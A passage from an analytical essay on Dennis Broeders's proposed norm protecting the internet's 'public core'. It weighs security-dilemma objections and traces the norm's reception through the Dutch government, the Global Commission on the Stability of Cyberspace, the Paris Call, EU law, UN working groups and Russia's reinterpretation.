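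This answers the objection, because it shows that a state can own part of a shared system and still owe something to the others who depend on it. In one respect, the case for such an obligation is even stronger for the internet than for a river. Switzerland, being upstream, has little to fear from Dutch pollution, but on the internet every country is both upstream and downstream of the others.

The analogy does not show that states already have such a duty online, or that they will accept one. The Rhine countries are a few neighbours with a treaty and a commission, while Broeders was proposing a norm without either. The legal grounds have not become much firmer since. Broeders and Sukumar report that the United States, Britain and New Zealand dispute whether states have a legal duty to stop harmful cyber operations from their territory, and they conclude that the norm's value so far is "political,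 but not legal". They also warn that pressing for that duty might help governments claim more control over the core, because the duty rests on a state's control over its territory.

### Holding back when others do not

The most serious objection concerns national security. Some states are better than others at using the internet for espionage and attack, which gives them a military and intelligence advantage. A state that agrees to leave the core alone gives up part of that advantage, while a rival may refuse to sign, or sign and cheat. The state that agreed would then be less safe than before.

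Broeders answers with the security dilemma, a concept he takes from the American political scientist Robert Jervis. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. They respond in kind, and the first state may end up in more danger than before. For example, a government might secretly enter another's network equipment to gather intelligence. If the other government finds the intrusion, it cannot tell whether it is espionage or preparation for an attack, so it assumes the worst and does the same. Broeders thinks such conflicts can easily escalate. He concludes that states should weigh the risk of holding back while others cheat against the risk of an arms race, and that clearer rules would benefit all of them in the long run.

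This is a good reason to want an agreement, but it does not answer the objection. The security dilemma explains why states would be safer if they all held back, but also why each one arms when it cannot be sure of the others, as in the earlier example of the hundred states. A government that accepts everything Broeders writes about escalation can still decide to keep its capabilities until it can tell what its rivals are doing.

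He offers no such way. He mentions confidence-building measures, such as exchanging information about national cyber strategies, which can make misunderstandings less likely. But a state that intends to cheat can take part in them without revealing anything important. Domestic oversight of intelligence agencies, which he also recommends, would help more where parliaments and courts are independent, though foreign governments could rarely see the results. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an uncomfortable precedent because international inspectors check whether states without nuclear weapons keep their promises.

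However, the objection is weaker for some kinds of interference. False routes show up in routing data that outsiders can study, as RIPE NCC did after the YouTube incident. False records in the DNS root would also be hard to hide. Secret software flaws and weakened encryption standards are much harder to detect. The functional definition mostly covers damage that people can see. States would also give up less by accepting it, since they could go on spying in ways that leave forwarding and naming intact. The narrow norm therefore has a better chance of lasting without inspectors than the broad one in the book, though it would leave much of the agencies' work unrestricted.

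Even when damage is visible, it can be hard to establish who caused it. Broeders and Sukumar note that most routing incidents come from configuration mistakes, so a guilty state can easily claim that it made one. Exposure does not always lead to restraint either. They describe how Russia has repeatedly diverted internet traffic for occupied parts of Ukraine through its own networks, a practice researchers had documented before the full-scale invasion of 2022. In their view, an explicit norm will not stop violations alone, but it gives other states the language to condemn them. That is close to the benchmark Broeders proposed in 2015. It is worth having, but a government that fears losing its advantage to a rival needs more assurance than such a norm provides.

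## How the book was received and what became of its norm

### The Dutch government's answer

The Dutch cabinet took more than a year to reply to the council. In a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, Foreign Minister Koenders (2016) accepted much of the council's reasoning. He agreed that the core has features of an international public good and that the Netherlands should show restraint in activities that could affect it. He also acknowledged that a state intervention lawful in itself could still harm other countries through the core. But he called the council's definition inconclusive, and the cabinet took only the internet's core protocols as its starting point.

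Restraint is a weaker promise than a neutral zone, because a government can show restraint and still interfere. Koenders also resisted the proposal to keep CERTs separate from intelligence agencies, because he thought complete separation was difficult or undesirable. He wrote that the agencies often detect advanced attacks before anyone else and share their findings with the National Cyber Security Centre so that companies can protect themselves. This is useful, but it does not address Broeders's concern that foreign technicians would stop trusting a centre with ties to intelligence agencies. The cabinet was closer to Broeders on encryption, having concluded in January 2016 that legal limits on it were undesirable for the time being.

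Some members of parliament wanted firmer commitments. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2016), a record of the lower house's written exchange with the cabinet, Labour members asked for special protection of the DNS and the core protocols from both the Dutch government and foreign ones. The cabinet replied that TCP/IP certainly belonged to the core and that it would consider the DNS and routing in further research. D66, a liberal party, asked the cabinet to promise not to support any proposal for government interference with the internet's technical workings. The cabinet did not promise this, but said it would balance freedom, security and economic interests, and test any necessary interference against existing law.

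D66 also asked how the cabinet's position fitted with its own bills. One would give the gambling regulator a power that D66 said interfered with the internet's technical workings. Others concerned hacking computers abroad and collecting data in bulk as it passed through the Netherlands. The cabinet denied that the gambling bill touched the technical workings but didn't explain why. On intelligence, it cited stronger oversight, including binding advance approval by an independent committee. It added that the Netherlands had to obey only the international rules it had accepted. Although the cabinet had adopted the principle of restraint, it gave up none of the disputed powers in this exchange.

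*Building Digital Bridges*, the Dutch government's 2017 international cyber strategy, included restraint towards the public core in one of its six guiding principles. The government also submitted a proposal to the UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which was negotiating norms for cyberspace in 2016 and 2017. The strategy also called for "internationally credible intervention capabilities" and enough room for lawful, necessary and proportional cyber operations. Such operations can conflict with restraint towards the public core, since an operation against an adversary may work by altering a route or a DNS record.

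The expert group finished in 2017 without a consensus report. Broeders noted in his Observer Research Foundation essay that its members had reportedly disagreed over how international law applies online. The failure is therefore weak evidence of what they thought of the Dutch proposal.

Others had taken up the idea by then. In 2016 the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the internet's technical development, wrote about the engineers' shared stewardship of the "public core". A commission led by Carl Bildt, a former Swedish prime minister, urged UN members to agree not to use cyber weapons against the internet's core infrastructure.

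### The Global Commission's norm

The most influential version of the norm came from the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace (GCSC), which the Dutch government had announced in its 2017 strategy. Its first chair was Marina Kaljurand, a former Estonian foreign minister. It had about thirty members, who were former ministers, officials, engineers and academics from 16 countries. They included Americans, Russians and Chinese, but they took part as individuals, so their agreement did not commit their governments.

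Broeders spoke at a hearing of the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace in Tallinn in 2017. According to the commission's *The Public Core Principle* (2017), he distinguished an "inner core" from an "outer core". The inner core consists of the forwarding and naming functions, their infrastructure, and the people who run them day to day. The outer core consists of functions whose importance for the whole internet is uncertain or changes with circumstances.

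The norm appeared that November in the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's *Call to Protect the Public Core of the Internet* (2017). Its single sentence asks governments and everyone else not to "intentionally and substantially" damage the core's "general availability or integrity", and with it the stability of cyberspace, or to "knowingly allow" others to do so. It opens with a proviso that preserves existing rights and obligations. The final version of 2019 omits this, as commission member Wolfgang Kleinwächter reports in CircleID's *Advancing Cyberstability*. Both versions are voluntary.

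Broeders's norm applied to governments, whereas the commission's also applies to companies, criminals and anyone else. The words "knowingly allow" extend the commission's norm to a government that tolerates an attack from its territory. In other respects the commission's norm is narrower than the book's strict wording, because it covers only damage that is both deliberate and substantial.

The commission's emphasis on damage also closes a gap in the book's norm, which depended on a state's motives. *The Public Core Principle* gives the example of source address validation, a check that stops packets with false sender addresses, which attackers use to flood websites. Most internet providers had been slow to introduce it because it protects other networks rather than their own, but the Chinese government required it. A state that requires this check interferes with how networks handle traffic,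 perhaps partly for its own benefit, but does not damage the core. The commission's norm would therefore allow the requirement without anyone having to examine the state's motives.

The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace defined the core in May 2018, after a working group had surveyed experts on communications infrastructure and cyber defence. The experts scored categories of infrastructure from zero ("unworthy of special protection") to ten (essential to include). *Norms Through Singapore* (2018), published by the commission, gives the range of the results, from 6.02 to 9.01, but not the score for each category or the number of experts who took part. Even the lowest category scored above the midpoint, so the survey offered little reason to leave anything out.

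The resulting definition has four parts:

1. Packet routing and forwarding, including internet exchanges, the main routers of large networks, the routing protocols and the supply chain for the equipment.
2. Naming and numbering, including the DNS, the registries, the distribution of IP addresses and widely used public look-up servers.
3. Cryptographic mechanisms of security and identity, including the keys and certificates that let a browser check that a website is genuine, and the processes for setting cryptographic standards.
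4. Physical transmission media, including cables on land and under the sea, their landing stations, and the data centres that support them.

The commission's definition settles some questions that Broeders had left open. Exchanges are in the core, for example, and so are cables that serve whole regions or populations, but not those that serve only the customers of individual companies. But the commission went well beyond his minimal approach by including, for instance, password managers, which have no part in forwarding or naming. It also stressed that its lists were incomplete and that it might add to them. Digital Watch's *Advancing cyberstability* (2019) reports that, at a 2019 session of the UN's Internet Governance Forum, the definition was still only a working understanding.

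A government can more easily accept a broad definition of the core, one that includes every regional cable, when the norm forbids only deliberate and substantial damage. But whether an act breaks the norm then depends mostly on how "substantially" and "general" are interpreted, and the commission set no numerical threshold for either.

### How the two norms apply to Pakistan and to encryption

Pakistan's order to block YouTube would violate the book's strict norm if providers had to alter routes to carry it out. Under the milder wording, Pakistan could have defended the order.

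The commission's norm probably does not cover the incident, even though routing is the first item in its definition. Pakistan Telecom meant to block a website at home, and there is no sign that it meant to divert traffic from the rest of the world. The damage was also brief and limited to one company's addresses, so it probably did not harm the internet's *general* availability. PCCW Global passed the false route on through carelessness rather than knowingly allowing harm. The norm might apply if PCCW Global had understood the problem and left the route in place for days.

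The norm covers only deliberate damage, which is a serious limitation because most routing incidents are mistakes. At a discussion in December 2017, Vint Cerf, one of the engineers who designed TCP/IP, pointed out that both configuration errors and states threaten the core, according to Digital Watch's *Global commission on the stability of cyberspace* (2017). Leaving out errors may still be reasonable, since governments are unlikely to accept blame for every fault in a network they do not run.

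The commission's norm probably forbids states from weakening encryption standards, a practice that the 2016 workshop definition mostly did not cover. The commission lists the integrity of cryptographic standard-setting, and of the resulting standards, as part of the core. An agency that secretly builds a weakness into a standard intentionally damages that integrity. It could still claim that the damage was not substantial because nobody else knew of the flaw, but this is a poor defence when the standard is used worldwide.

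The commission reinforced this in 2018 with a separate norm against tampering with products during development or production, and mentioned cryptographic standards by name. Under another norm, states should set up a transparent procedure for deciding whether to disclose the software flaws they discover, with disclosure as the default. These two norms cover much of what worried Broeders about intelligence agencies without extending the core to every computer program. But agencies may still keep some flaws secret and tamper with a limited number of devices for espionage or criminal investigations. Under the public core norm, as under the workshop definition, they may also copy traffic from a cable.

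### Paris, Brussels and New York

The commission's wording spread quickly at first. In November 2018 the French government launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a declaration that states, companies and civil society organisations can support. One of its principles uses the term "public core" and repeats the commission's threshold of intentional and substantial damage. ICANN's 2019 briefing, *Meeting with the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace (GCSC)*, identifies references in the declaration to five of the commission's eight norms. Russia and China were not among the original supporters, and the United States joined only in 2021.

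The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 put the term "public core" into binding law, which Kleinwächter presents as a success for the norm. The act gives the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, the task of helping governments and EU institutions develop policies that keep the public core available and intact. This makes public authorities responsible for protecting the core, but unlike the norm, the act does not forbid any government to interfere with it.

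The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 has a similar purpose. It requires each member state's national cybersecurity strategy to include policies on the public core and, where relevant, its undersea cables. These policies must cover availability, integrity and also confidentiality, which the workshop and the commission had dropped.

At the United Nations, the norm's substance gained more acceptance than its name. According to ENSURED, a research project on global governance, two proposals approved by the General Assembly in 2018 led to a sixth and final expert group and a new Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), which all UN members could join. In *The (im)possibilities of addressing election interference and the public core*, Broeders (2021) examined whether the two bodies were willing and able to deal with the core. He treated interference with it as a "below-the-threshold" problem, meaning a hostile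 act that falls short of armed conflict.

Many governments were at least willing to discuss the norm. The commission counted 18 direct or indirect references to the public core in 49 comments from states on an early OEWG draft in 2020. The Dutch government was among those that argued for it, saying in *The Kingdom of the Netherlands’ response to the pre-draft report* that critical infrastructure increasingly crosses borders and that protecting it would benefit all countries.

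Both UN bodies agreed on consensus reports in 2021 that refer to the general availability and integrity of the internet. But the reports do not adopt the term "public core", and they treat the subject as part of critical infrastructure. This change probably made agreement easier, because states had already accepted a norm on critical infrastructure in 2015. It also weakened the original idea, because each state decides which of its own infrastructure is critical.

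### Russia's reading of the norm

In September 2021 the Russian government sent an ITU working group a paper on the risks of the existing system of internet governance. Russia referred to the public core but reached almost the opposite conclusion to Broeders. It argued that states had to guarantee the core's stability and integrity because cybercriminals and uncontrolled militarisation threatened it.

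The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace responded within two weeks with its *Statement on the Interpretation of the Norm on Non-Interference* (2021). It described its norm as primarily one of restraint, directed largely at states. The norm concerned malicious *use* of the internet and gave governments no new role in running it. Non-governmental bodies such as ICANN and the regional address registries already did that work, and the commission saw nothing to suggest that they did it badly.

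It also disputed Russia's account of the threat, saying that investigators had blamed groups linked to states in most past cases. Its examples were the DNSpionage attacks of 2018, an attack on the Swedish network operator Netnod that winter, and the 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued website certificates. It found only one case that was probably the work of criminals or vandals, the 2016 flood of traffic against the DNS company Dyn.

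Four named incidents are not many, and attribution is often uncertain. The count also leaves out the routine mistakes that Cerf had in mind. But Russia's conclusion would not follow even if criminals were the main threat, because police can pursue people who attack the DNS without governments taking charge of how it works.

Still, the commission had made the Russian reading easier by applying the norm to criminals as well as states, since governments are the obvious candidates to restrain criminals. Broeders's version applied only to states and so gave that reading less support, though he too wanted governments to promote the norm through the UN.

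The commission had already noted in *The Public Core Principle* that Russia, China and the other BRICS countries tended to call the whole internet a "global resource", while most other governments preferred "global public good". It thought "global resource" suggested that governments must step in to stop one nation from excluding another. It had hoped that talking about core functions would avoid the question of how far governments should be in charge, but Russia raised that question again.

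### Citation and conduct up to 2026

The Government of the Netherlands' *International Cyber Strategy (ICS) 2023-2028* (2023) continues to defend the public core in a more hostile setting. According to Digital Watch's *The Netherlands International Cyber Strategy 2023-2028*, the strategy emphasises protecting the internet's technical layer from fragmentation. SIDN's *Development of internet standards is no longer a purely technical matter* reports that the government is concerned about Russian and Chinese aggression and wants to counter the growing influence of non-Western countries over technical standards. In 2015, Broeders was at least as worried about what Western agencies were doing. NL Digital Government still lists the strategy on a page last updated in September 2026.

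A second UN working group ended in July 2025 with another consensus report. States agreed to continue the talks from 2026 in a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. This gives supporters of the norm a regular place to raise it, although the UN's norms for cyberspace remain voluntary.

Governments evidently find the idea useful to cite, but it is much harder to show that it has changed what they do. The DNSpionage attacks came to light a year after the commission published its norm, in the same month as the Paris Call, and the Netnod attack followed within weeks. Russia joined the UN consensus of 2021 but went on diverting traffic from occupied parts of Ukraine. Whether this violated the norm depends on the commission's threshold, since Russia could perhaps argue that the diversion affected one region and left the internet's general availability intact.

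These cases do not prove that the norm has had no effect. An agency that drops a plan to tamper with the DNS is unlikely to announce it, so successful restraint would leave little public evidence. It would be better evidence if a government changed a law or cancelled an operation and gave the norm as its reason. The Dutch cabinet had an early opportunity to do this in the 2016 exchange, but it defended its bills.
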